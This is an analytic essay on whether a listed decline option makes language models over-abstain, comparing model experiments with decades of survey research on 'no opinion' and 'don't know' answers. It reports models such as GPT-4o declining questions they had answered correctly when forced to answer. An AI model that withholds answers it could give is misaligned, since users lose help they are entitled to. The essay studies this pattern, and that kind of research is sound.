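# Does an easy way to decline lead language models to abstain from questions they could answer?

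## What a decline can mean, and how to tell the causes apart

Questionnaires, quizzes and prompts for language models often include a decline option, a way to respond without answering the question or completing the task. It may be a listed choice such as "don't know" or "Unknown", a sentence that permits "I'm not sure", or, for a model that carries out tasks with software, a command that reports the task as impossible. Someone who chooses it may not know the answer, but survey researchers have long disputed how often people choose it to avoid the work of answering. A similar question arises about language models, which sometimes decline questions that they answer correctly when the option is missing.

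Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.4-nano a logic puzzle in which Jack is an employee or a wage earner, employees earn wages, and every wage earner is human. Jack is also either a human or a phone, but not both, and iPhones are phones. The model was asked whether Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The right answer is "False", since Jack has to be human and so can't be a phone. The model answered "False" when the only choices were "True" and "False", but "Uncertain" when that was also a choice. When the researchers removed the "Uncertain" option, the model answered "False" again.

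The model's written reasoning leaves it unclear whether it already had the right answer when it chose "Uncertain". It wrote that nothing in the premises makes Jack an iPhone, which is a reason to answer "Uncertain", and stopped one step before concluding that Jack must be human. A model that gets this far and has to pick between "True" and "False" will probably pick "False", and will be right partly by luck. Ling and colleagues read the same reasoning more generously, as a refutation of the claim. The last prompt also told the model to pay more attention and to overcome its limits, so the list of answers was not the only change.

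### Kinds of decline, and two ways to count them

Abstention means declining because the answer is, or is said to be, unknown or uncertain, while refusal means declining because the request looks harmful or breaks a rule. Many researchers use one word for both. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, for example, counts any failure to answer as abstention, whether the reason is missing knowledge or human values.

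Refusing a sensitive request and abstaining for lack of knowledge may be related inside a model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one about something fictional or unsupported, one requesting something real but sensitive, and two near-copies that deserved a normal answer. They then compared the activations of six models, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Going from a normal prompt to a declined one shifted the activations in much the same direction for both kinds of decline (a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical). A classifier trained to detect refusals also separated abstentions from normal prompts with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions managed only 58 to 63% on refusals, not far above chance. Training a model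 to refuse could therefore plausibly make it abstain more too. However, the study kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which leaves out the borderline questions where this effect would matter most.

Over-abstention is abstaining on a question that the same model answers correctly when it has to answer. Lazy abstention is over-abstention that happens because declining saves work. "Lazy" refers to a measurable pattern, roughly that a model declines more often when an answer takes more steps, among questions it would get right equally often. The term does not imply that the model feels effort. The closest term for people is satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to get by instead of doing the mental work a good answer needs.

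When a respondent can decline questions, coverage is the share it answers, rightly or wrongly, and conditional accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option for declining. The model got 63.7% right without the fifth option. With it, the model got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Coverage was therefore 43.4%, and conditional accuracy was 69.1% (30.0 divided by 43.4).

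Conditional accuracy rose by about five points, but the number of right answers fell by more than half, which is a poor trade if right answers matter. GPT-4o also over-abstained. It got 637 questions right the first time and answered only 434 the second time, so it must have declined at least 203 questions that it had answered correctly. However, besides adding an option, the second prompt urged great care, warned that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one), and recommended playing safe.

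### How an assistant model is made

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests and responses, and some of those responses may be "I don't know". Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer.

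The second kind of score can discourage declining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) points out that the standard scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Instruction tuning on examples of "I don't know" pushes models toward declining. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can check at which stage a tendency to decline appears.

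### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for a decline is real ignorance, where the respondent doesn't have the answer, can't work it out, and says so. Saved work means the respondent could work out the answer, but declining takes less effort. Avoided error means the respondent has a probable answer but isn't sure enough of it, given how bad a mistake would be. A trained habit means that training has tied declining to some feature of the prompt, such as the presence of an extra option, so the model declines when it sees that feature, whether or not it could have answered.

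More than one of these explanations can be true of a single decline, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | (a) Remove the option | (b) Make the question less laborious | (c) Raise the penalty for error | (d) Change the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ignorance | Answers no better than guesses | Little change | Declines replace blind guesses only | Declines fall if training supplies the missing knowledge |
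| Saved work | Answers better than guesses, provided the respondent now does the work | Declines fall | Declines do not fall; hasty guesses may turn into declines | Declines rise on long questions if training rewards brevity |
| Avoided error | Answers better than guesses, with many mistakes | Little change, if the chance of being right stays the same | Declines rise, starting with the least certain answers | Declines follow the penalty used in training |
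| Trained habit | Answers better than guesses, perhaps as good as on other questions | Little change | Little change | Declines follow how often training showed or rewarded them |

Few experiments change only one thing. Ling and colleagues, for example, found that models chose "Unknown" more often when a proof needed more steps. A longer proof takes more work, but it also offers more chances to make a mistake. The result therefore fits three explanations about equally well: the model was saving work, avoiding an error, or didn't know the answer. A clean test would compare questions that differ only in how much work they need, and that the model gets right equally often when it has to answer.

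Removing the option to decline doesn't always show whether someone declined out of ignorance or to avoid work. A person who wanted to avoid work can still do so by ticking any box, and will then look ignorant. Forced answers well above chance are therefore evidence against ignorance, but answers at chance level are consistent with either explanation.

Confidence only partly helps to tell the causes apart. In the GPT-4o experiment, the model's confidence before it had the option to decline predicted its declines about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question did. Kumaran and colleagues then added a pattern of activity that they associated with high or low confidence to a second model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. With the same prompt, the decline rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. A habit that responds only to the wording of the prompt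 would not produce that change. But low confidence accompanies both ignorance and avoided error, so it can't distinguish between them. The researchers also built their pattern from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the decline option, so the pattern may partly encode the choice to decline itself.

Changing the wrong-answer penalty (the points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and an abstention 0) looks like the best way to isolate declines meant to avoid errors. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran an equivalent test on 12 versions of small open models. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average decline rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence required by the scoring rule from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage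 point. Declining therefore seems much more like a habit than a weighing of risks, at least in models of this size. Moon also warns against inferring the cause from a bad score. When forced to answer, these models got only 35 to 61% of the questions right, so a poor score under a penalty could come from not knowing the answers or from deciding badly when to abstain.

Training makes it harder to tell whether a model declines to avoid an error or out of habit. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that leading models hardly ever abstained when a prompt only announced a heavy penalty for errors, but that building the penalty into reinforcement learning did produce abstentions. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained with a severe penalty declined even school mathematics problems that it had always solved before. The training produced this behaviour because declining avoids errors, but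 the model had hardly any errors left to avoid on those particular problems, so declining them is a habit.

### Correcting for guesses

Column (a) of the table depends on distinguishing knowledge from lucky guesses. Hidden knowledge means the correct answers, beyond those expected from guessing, that people or models give when they have to answer questions they had declined. The correction for guessing is the usual way to estimate it.

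Suppose a share k of the declined questions was really known, and that the respondent guesses at random on the rest, with a chance g of being right. The share of correct forced answers, p, is then k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives

k = (p − g) / (1 − g).

In an invented example, a respondent faces 100 four-option questions and declines 20 of them. The examiner then insists on answers to those 20, and 8 are right. So p is 0.40, g is 0.25, and k is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. That makes four known questions, plus four lucky guesses among the other 16. But 20 questions are too few to be sure the respondent knew any of the answers, because someone who knew none would still get 8 or more right about one time in ten.

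With two options, the formula becomes 2p − 1. Ling and colleagues applied it to the true-or-false puzzles on which their models had chosen "Unknown". When made to answer, the models got about 66% right, which gives a known share of 32%. That share ranged from 5% to 67% across models and puzzle sets. Ling and colleagues call 32% a strict lower bound, which seems too strong. A model that answers "False" whenever it fails to find a proof, as may have happened with Jack, isn't guessing at random. If false statements were common among the declined puzzles, this rule alone would lift the score above 50%.

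In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, the test theorist Lord (1974) called the idea that people either know an answer or guess blindly "usually totally implausible". People often know enough to rule out some options. Frary's teaching module for examiners, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, accordingly describes tests in which candidates should skip a question only if they would be guessing among all the choices. In the invented example, a respondent who could rule out two wrong options on 12 of the 20 questions, and guessed blindly on the other 8, would also expect to get 8 right without fully knowing any of the answers.

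The GPT-4o data show how much this matters. If the model would have got the same 300 answers right both times on the questions it chose to answer, then it was originally right on 337 (60%) of the 566 questions it later declined. With g at 25%, the known share of the declined questions is 46%. But one sample question asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and the options include "Golden Gate", which isn't a person, and Linus Pauling, who died in 1994. If one option in four is that easy to rule out, g is a third and the known share drops to 39%. If two are, g is a half and the share drops to 19%.

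Models can also score well above 25% for reasons the test designers did not intend. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered 67% of four-option reading questions with the passage removed, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 53%. It is therefore safer to measure g than to infer it from the number of options. The correction matters most for the answers used to look for hidden knowledge, because they come from questions with no "don't know" option. Cor and Sood note in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* that people guess at least as often on such questions as on those that offer one.

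The estimate of k can also be too low, because a respondent with a firm but false belief does worse than a guesser. The method needs a right answer to score against, and opinion questions have none. So an answer given under pressure may reveal a view the person had kept back, or it may be a non-attitude, an opinion made up on the spot because the question seemed to require one.

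## Opinion surveys: does "no opinion" save people the work of answering?

Survey researchers worried about people inventing answers long before they worried about people saying "no opinion" to avoid the work of answering. In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse examined a panel of US adults who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many of these people had no opinion to begin with and had given invented answers, or "non-attitudes", out of courtesy or to avoid looking ignorant.

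Converse had good reasons to doubt that people had changed their minds. The overall split on each question hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as closely as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should add up over time.

Converse then tried a simple model in which everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. Those who stayed on the same side are a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who picked the same side twice by chance. For a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the model predicted a correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers of 0 among the switchers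 and 0.47 among the rest. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse allowed that a few people really had changed their minds on those.

Converse's respondents could decline to answer, although his work is often used to argue for offering that option, since people who can't decline will presumably invent something. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, reprints the 1956 wording. Interviewers began by saying that "we don't expect everyone to have an opinion about all of these", and before each answer they asked whether the person had an opinion. The random answers therefore came from people who had turned down a chance to decline, so some people with no opinion evidently answer even when they're offered a way out.

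Some people who would otherwise answer a question choose "don't know" when it is offered. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose experiments Smith summarises, found that offering "don't know" typically raised its share of responses by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a similar experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 4.7% of people did not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when interviewers didn't mention "don't know", and 22.4% did not when interviewers mentioned it.

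Other researchers reanalysed Converse's panel and attributed the apparently random answers to vague questions, which can draw different answers from someone whose opinion hasn't changed. Smith thought the evidence for non-attitudes was substantial but doubted that there was a sharp line between having a real opinion and having none. Some of that evidence comes from questions about laws that hardly anyone has heard of. About 26 to 31% of a national sample gave opinions on two such laws, but many of them seem to have reasoned from the law's name rather than answered at random. They took the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, for a measure against inflation, and supported it because they opposed inflation.

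### Krosnick's theory

Answering an opinion question properly takes several steps: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, forming a judgement, and matching that judgement to one of the available answers. Some people go through these steps carelessly and settle for the first answer that seems acceptable. Others skip the memory search or the judgement altogether. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick called both shortcuts satisficing and argued that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase.

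A "no opinion" option suits people who want to avoid the work of answering, because it is a respectable answer to any question and takes no thought. Suppose an interviewer asks whether the government should keep the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die. Someone who has never considered the matter but has firm views about inheritance and taxes in general could probably work out a position in half a minute. If the survey offers "no opinion", that person can choose it immediately, and the researcher then loses an opinion that a little effort would have produced.

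Whether an opinion produced in this way existed beforehand depends partly on definition. Converse would have counted some such opinions as non-attitudes. Krosnick needs only that the answer follows from things the person really believes, so that the same person would give much the same answer again. Removing the "no opinion" option would test whether people who decline have usable opinions. The extra answers should be about as good as the others if they do, and noise if they don't.

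### Three household surveys

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), using experiments in three household surveys from around 1990. Each experiment compared people who were offered a "no opinion" option with people who weren't.

One question in Study 1 asked about party identification, meaning the political party people felt they belonged to. When the question offered a "no opinion" option, 12.5% gave no opinion, compared with 1.0% when it didn't. To measure the quality of the answers, the researchers asked again later and correlated the two sets. The correlation was 0.73 with the option and 0.70 without it. They calculated that the correlation without the option would have been 0.59 if the people whom the option drew away had answered at random. The extra answers given without the option therefore looked much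 more like real opinions than random answers.

In Study 2, interviewers gave 1,182 adults the facts about a proposal and its price before asking them to vote on it, so ignorance of the issue should have mattered less than in an ordinary poll. Offering a way to abstain still raised abstentions from 4.7% to 17.2%. People were more likely to take the option if they were less educated or if they voted by secret ballot instead of telling the interviewer their vote.

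The researchers judged the quality of answers by whether support for a proposal fell as its price rose, as it should if people have weighed the proposal rather than voted at random. If leaving out the "no opinion" option had led many people to vote at random, support should have depended less on price. The researchers found no reliable change of this kind.

Offering a "no opinion" option had its largest effect in Study 3, where it raised the share of people declining from 6% to 29%. Among the least educated, the share rose from 11% to 46%. People also chose the option more often on questions late in the interview, as did those who said they had put little effort into answering. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that "no opinion" options mostly discourage people from reporting opinions they have. Many survey organisations now leave the option out.

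### How well the evidence supports the conclusion

Less educated people may find opinion questions more work to answer, as Krosnick's theory requires, but on average they also know less about politics. Education is used here as a proxy for ability, but it would be nearly as good a proxy for ignorance. The least educated would choose "no opinion" most often even if everyone who chose it were answering truthfully.

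The secret ballot can also be interpreted in two ways. Krosnick and colleagues took secrecy to weaken motivation, because people voting in secret don't have to justify their vote to an interviewer. But people also dislike admitting ignorance to an interviewer, which is how Converse explained non-attitudes. Secrecy removes that embarrassment, so it should also lead more people who have no opinion to say so.

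Self-reported effort is even weaker evidence. Someone who has no opinion on a question has little to think about, and may accurately report making little effort. Declining could also lead people to report low effort, if they notice that they have declined a lot and infer that they weren't trying.

The difference between early and late questions is harder to explain by ignorance. People know as much about politics at the end of an interview as at the start, but they are more tired and keener to finish. If the late questions were no harder or more obscure than the early ones, this difference looks like the study's best evidence that some people decline to answer in order to save work, though it doesn't show how many do.

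The argument therefore depends on the comparisons of answer quality, which mostly showed no detectable difference. In Study 1, leaving out the "no opinion" option lowered the correlation from 0.73 to 0.70, about a fifth of the drop to 0.59 expected if everyone who would have chosen the option had answered at random. If the measured drop is accurate, and the correlation falls in proportion to the share of random answers, about one in five of these people answered at random and the rest had something to report. But the drop of 0.03 is small enough to be due to chance, so the true share could be zero or well above a fifth.

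Study 2 is less conclusive. Krosnick and colleagues simulated how votes would have depended on price if the extra voters had chosen at random, and compared this with the real votes. The difference was significant only at p < .10 in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only and is easier to pass than the usual kind. The option drew away about one voter in eight, so even if all of them had voted at random, the effect of price would have fallen by only about an eighth. A survey of 1,182 people can easily miss a change of that size. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the extra votes were better than random, and it can't show that they were as good as the others.

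Some people who decline to answer have thought about the question and are torn, so those who decline can't all be sorted into the ignorant and the lazy. The 1956 and 1960 election surveys recorded "not sure, it depends" separately from "no opinion", and Smith calculates that these ambivalent replies made up 34% of the replies that took no side in 1956 and 41% in 1960. Someone who is torn has done the work of answering and may know a lot about the subject. If required to take a side, this person will pick one, perhaps a different one next time, and so will look like someone answering at random.

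### The same test online

Krosnick and colleagues studied people who were interviewed, but most opinion surveys now take place online, where no interviewer is waiting for a reply. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the comparison with 4,810 US adults from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. The survey ran in late 2022 and asked about eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage, vaccine mandates, border security and two taxes. Everyone could choose between two sides, such as "support" and "oppose". A random half could also choose "don't know", which was listed last.

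The researchers told both groups beforehand that they could leave any question blank, but almost nobody did. The group without a "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%), while the group with one declined to answer 2,868 of 19,240 (15%). At least on a panel like this one, letting people skip questions is no substitute for listing "don't know" as an option.

One respondent wrote to the researchers about this. The survey repeated some questions with the formats swapped, so this person chose "don't know" on the estate tax and then, a few pages later, got the same question without that option. The respondent wrote, "I did not change from not knowing to knowing", and asked the researchers to treat the second answer as invalid. The respondent could have left the question blank, but apparently didn't see that as an option.

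Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, likewise reports that people skip far fewer questions online than in interviews. This may be partly because an interviewer can record "I don't know" even when it wasn't offered as an option, while people answering online can't give that reply unless the form has a box for it.

People declined much more often on some issues than on others. On most issues, between 6 and 13% chose "don't know" when it was offered, but 20% did so on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. People who knew less about politics also declined more often. Elkjær and Wlezien measured political knowledge with five factual questions at the end of the survey, and people who got at most one right declined 22.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those who got at least four right. As the researchers acknowledge, these differences don't show which of the two theories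 is right, because a harder question takes more work and is also more likely to be one that people can't answer.

As a sharper test, Elkjær and Wlezien had people rate how sure they were of each answer. People who were offered "no opinion" but answered anyway were more confident than people who were never offered it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien infer that the option had removed people with weak opinions or none. Satisficing could also produce this effect, though they see no reason why it would. People who want to avoid the work but have no way to decline may answer in haste and then feel unsure of their answers. The difference in confidence therefore shows that the option removes unsure people, but not whether thinking harder would have made them sure.

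The rating question may also have given people a reason to decline. It appeared only after an answer, so anyone who chose "don't know" skipped it, and people could have noticed this after the first issue or two. Smith lists avoiding follow-up questions among the reasons people with opinions decline. Some of the 15% may have declined for this reason.

### How many answers were random?

Elkjær and Wlezien's main test compared the balance of opinion with and without a "don't know" option. Random answers split evenly between two sides, so they pull the result toward 50–50. If leaving out the option produces random answers, majorities among people who took a side should be smaller without it.

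Overall, they found little sign of this. The majority side did better when "no opinion" was offered on six of the eight issues, but most of these differences were too small to rule out chance, and the average difference was 1 percentage point (p = 0.12). Leaving the option out seems to do little harm if the goal is only to learn how opinion divides.

A small effect on the balance of opinion doesn't mean that few people answered at random, however. Suppose that a share d of people would decline if they could, and that a share r of those answer at random when they can't. Everyone else, including the remaining would-be decliners, supports the policy at a rate m. Support without the option is then (1 − dr)m + dr/2, which falls short of m by

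d × r × (m − ½).

In this survey, d averages roughly 15% and m about 68%. At those values, the shortfall would be at most 2.7 points even if everyone who would have declined answered by tossing a coin. It would be zero on an issue that divides people evenly. The test is therefore quite insensitive, and it can't detect random answers at all on close issues.

The same formula, with a shortfall of 1 point, gives an estimate for r of 0.01/(0.15 × 0.18), or 37%. Elkjær and Wlezien did their own calculation and also report that 37% of the people who would have declined answered at random, while the rest had a preference. They estimate that the random share was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed.

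These numbers divide the declines between real ignorance and saved work, but the overall figure is much less certain than it looks. A 1-point difference with p = 0.12 is compatible with a true difference from slightly below zero to a little over 2 points, so r could be between zero and about four-fifths. The estimate also assumes that people who decline despite having a preference have the same preferences, on average, as people who answer. If they lean the other way, their sincere answers would also reduce the majority, and the formula would count those answers as random.

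The evidence is better for people who know little about politics. On the estate tax, 39% of those who took a side when offered the option favoured keeping it. Without the option, this group split almost evenly, a shift of about 10 points. Leaving out the option also moved their answers toward an even split on abortion, by 7.2 points, and on an infrastructure bill, by 5.6 points. Well-informed people's answers hardly changed on any of these issues, as one would expect if the less informed were guessing.

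The shift on the estate tax was larger than random guessing alone would predict. About 56% of the least informed chose "don't know" on that question when it was offered. If all of them had guessed at random without that option, support for keeping the tax would have been 0.44 × 39% + 0.56 × 50%, or about 45%. It was about 49%. The extra 4 points could easily be chance, since by a rough count fewer than 200 poorly informed people took a side when the option was present. Or people with no settled view may have leaned toward keeping things as they are. On three of the eight issues, the least informed didn't move in the predicted direction. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that they may have been satisficing on those issues, or answering from a rule of thumb.

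This matters most for research that compares groups. Leaving out the "don't know" option changed the gap in support between the least and best informed respondents by more than five points on four issues, and on two of them reversed which group was more supportive. Since people with more income and education tend to know more, a survey without the option could report a difference between rich and poor that partly reflects how many in each group were guessing.

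### When answering is less work than declining

Giving an opinion can be as easy as declining to give one, though Krosnick's theory treats "no opinion" as the easy way out. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Six of the organisations, including a "World Space Agency" and a "Prague Energy Transition Initiative", didn't exist, so any opinion of them was false, though it may have been sincere.

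Andersen and colleagues found that faster responses were associated with more invented opinions. If people had formed these opinions by puzzling over the name, as they apparently did with the Monetary Control Act, their responses should have been slower than usual. Andersen and colleagues infer that many people were putting as little effort as possible into the survey, and that clicking on an opinion was the quickest way through it. An explicit "don't know" option greatly reduced the number of invented opinions, but fast responses predicted them equally well with or without it.

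Speed is an imperfect measure of effort, because someone who confuses a familiar-sounding name like "World Space Agency" with a real agency will also answer fast. Still, the result supports the earlier warning that someone avoiding work may tick any box. In an interview, "no opinion" may be the easiest response, unless it prompts the interviewer to ask again, but on a web page it takes one click, the same as giving an opinion.

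Removing the option can also push people toward mild answers. Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and offered half of them the answer "Never heard of this person". Among those not offered it, 34% reported some confidence and 42% not too much. Those figures were 14 and 17 points lower in the other half, while the shares with a lot of confidence and with none were about the same. People who hadn't heard of Modi had evidently picked one of the two mild answers when they couldn't say so. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked the strong answers just as often.

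The two mild answers lost nearly the same amount, so the balance between confidence and lack of confidence barely changed, even though the option drew away around three in ten people. An analyst who looked only at that balance would have concluded that leaving out the option did no harm. Pew is now inclined to offer the option in the online surveys it uses for international comparisons.

### Where each side is right

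Krosnick seems to be right about familiar issues and well-informed people. When people who would have declined have to answer, they divide in much the same way as those who chose to answer, so the option mainly reduces the number of answers researchers get. Converse's worry applies better to obscure issues and poorly informed people, whose answers do look partly random when they can't decline. Ghassim reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. *How Explicit “I Don’t Know” Options Affect Survey Responses* concludes that the options cause some satisficing but that their likely benefit to the data grows with the mental demands of the question. This makes the choice difficult for survey designers, because Krosnick's theory also predicts the most satisficing on demanding questions.

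None of these studies directly tested whether people decline to save work, by changing only how much work a question took. The comparison between early and late questions comes closest, because it varies how tired people are. The other evidence shows that many people who decline could have given a usable answer. They may decline to save work, but they may also have a view that they don't trust enough to report.

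Some of these findings, such as those about education, secret ballots and wanting to finish the interview, have no obvious counterpart in language models. The difference between being free to skip a question and seeing an option to decline might apply to models, because a model that writes its own replies can nearly always write "I don't know", whether or not the prompt mentions it. If models resemble Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents in this respect, how often they decline unprompted will be a poor guide to how often they decline when "Unknown" is on the list.

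These surveys had to measure the quality of answers indirectly, but in a factual quiz a researcher can insist on an answer from someone who said "don't know" and check whether it is correct.

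## Factual quizzes: do people who say "don't know" know the answer?

Saying "don't know" on a factual quiz is a closer parallel to a language model's declines than saying "no opinion" in a poll, because a factual question has a right answer. Researchers can press people who declined for an answer and compare their accuracy with guessing. Political scientists have done much of this work, because they use short quizzes to measure how much citizens know about politics. They usually mark "don't know" as wrong, so they would underestimate the public's knowledge if many of the people who said it knew the answer.

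### Mondak's argument

The political scientist Jeffery Mondak thought that people who say "don't know" sometimes know the answer. In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2000), he found that "don't know" and wrong answers behaved differently in statistical analysis, which is odd if both simply mean ignorance. One possible reason was that knowledge comes in degrees, so someone who says "don't know" may still know enough to rule out an option. Mondak also blamed personality, arguing, as Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) restate it, that self-confident people and risk-takers guess more, which raises their scores.

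Suppose two people each know the answers to 4 out of 10 questions, and each question has three options. The cautious one says "don't know" to the other six and scores 4. The bold one guesses at those six, gets about two right by luck, and scores about 6. Mondak recommended leaving "don't know" off the list, as educational testers do, so that everyone guesses and bolder people gain no advantage.

The argument also appears in the debate about why men score higher than women on these quizzes, a gap that persists throughout adulthood. *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* describes Mondak and Davis's suggestion that part of the gap comes from scoring "don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If women guess less often than men who know equally little, they will score lower.

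But the bold and cautious quiz-takers know the same amount, and the cautious one isn't withholding any known answers. Personality can therefore distort scores even if every "don't know" is sincere and accurate. Removing the "don't know" option might make the scores fairer without uncovering any knowledge.

Higher scores on a quiz without a "don't know" option are, by themselves, little evidence that people who say "don't know" know the answer. Miller and Orr ran a web experiment with three versions of a quiz, which encouraged "don't know" answers, discouraged them, or omitted the option. Scores were highest when the option was omitted, and they recommended that design. But blind guessing would also raise scores, so we need to know whether they rise by more than luck would produce.

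### Pressing people for an answer

The most direct test is to ask people who answered "don't know" for their best guess. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) did this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, and the guesses were statistically no better than chance. This suggests that these people lacked even partial knowledge, because ruling out just one wrong option would have lifted their guesses above chance.

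People who said "don't know" to avoid effort could also have picked any answer when pressed, but this seems less of a problem here than in an opinion survey. Forming a view on the estate tax takes some thought, whereas a person either remembers a politician's job title or doesn't, so declining saves little effort. The test could also have missed a small amount of hidden knowledge, since "no better than chance" means only that any difference from chance was too small to detect.

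Robert Luskin and John Bullock took a different approach in 2011, using two national survey experiments that randomly varied whether a quiz's introduction encouraged or discouraged "don't know". Nobody had to answer a question after declining it, so nobody had to contradict an earlier response. If some people who say "don't know" do know the answer, discouraging that response should produce more right answers than guessing can explain.

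In *A Measurement Gap* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025), people given the discouraging introduction got 60.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, or 47.1% after correcting for guesses. The correction counts every wrong answer as an unlucky guess and uses these to estimate the number of lucky ones. On a three-option question, for example, two wrong guesses imply one right guess. By this estimate, 22% of the right answers were lucky guesses. That may be too high, since some people who answered wrongly may have firmly believed their answer rather than guessed.

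Luskin and Bullock concluded that the gain from discouraging "don't know" on multiple-choice questions was spurious. On open-ended questions, where people have no list to guess from, discouraging it improved scores only slightly. They wrote, "Anyone searching for large caches of hidden knowledge, it appears, should look elsewhere" (quoted in the blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know*, 2011).

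Shen and colleagues note that a neutral introduction had the same effect as the one that discouraged "don't know". People seem to assume they're supposed to answer unless told otherwise. Similarly, in the online opinion survey, almost nobody skipped a question until "don't know" was listed as an option.

### How much is 3%?

Researchers often put hidden knowledge at about 3%, but they don't always mean 3% of the same thing. Cor and Sood, drawing on the two experiments above and two other works, say that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know" on a multiple-choice question. *using guess*, the guide to a software package that corrects scores for guessing, says that about 3% of "don't know" responses hide knowledge, and attributes that figure to Luskin and Bullock.

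The share of people who know a fact but decline to answer can be quite different from the share of "don't know" answers that come from people who know it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 600 know a fact and 200 say "don't know". If 3% of those who know the fact decline, they number 18, or 9% of the declines. If 3% of those who decline know the fact, they number only 6, or 1% of those who know it. The numbers are small in both cases, but anyone comparing people with models has to use the same denominator for each.

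In the GPT-4o experiment described earlier, the model declined at least 32% of the questions it had answered correctly without the option to decline (203 of 637). The figure for people, on Cor and Sood's definition, is 3%. The comparison is rough because some of the model's correct answers were lucky and its instructions called for more caution than most quizzes do. Still, a tenfold difference makes it hard to assume that "don't know" means the same thing for the model as it does for people.

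### Does personality matter after all?

Mondak's observation that "don't know" and wrong answers differ leaves open which of them reflects more knowledge. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model that estimates each person's knowledge from all their answers, and how likely people at each level of knowledge are to answer rightly, wrongly or not at all. Jessee found that people who say "don't know" ranked below both those who answer rightly and those who answer wrongly in estimated knowledge. If they had partial knowledge, they should have ranked between the two groups. The pattern also held across personality types, contrary to the idea that a timid person's "don't know" means something different from a bold person's.

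This method is somewhat circular. Its model estimates knowledge from correct answers, so it will tend to underestimate what people know if they habitually decline questions they could answer. Jessee's result is therefore most useful alongside Sturgis and colleagues' experiment, in which people who said "don't know" then had to answer.

Other evidence links "don't know" to uncertainty without showing whether people could have answered. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (Graham, 2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half the variation in how confident the others were in their answers. When some people decline a question, others are evidently unsure of their answers to it. Those who decline may not know the answer, or they may have one in mind and want to avoid a mistake.

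Researchers still disagree. Shen and colleagues cite work as recent as 2023 that supports Mondak's view, some of it about differences between men and women. Their own experiment provides evidence against that view. In 2017 they gave Americans a quiz on nine politically charged facts, such as where Barack Obama was born. One version had no "don't know" option, as is common in commercial polls. Another had the option and an introduction saying that it was fine not to know.

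The second version lowered the share of right answers by about 17 percentage points when the right answer suited the respondent's party, but didn't lower it otherwise. The first version also mentioned what other people believed, but removing that alone made no difference. If people had been hiding knowledge, the share should have fallen on both kinds of question, so the answers that disappeared look more like partisan guesses that happened to be right. However, people who accept a fact that embarrasses their own party are probably surer of it than most, and so less likely to decline.

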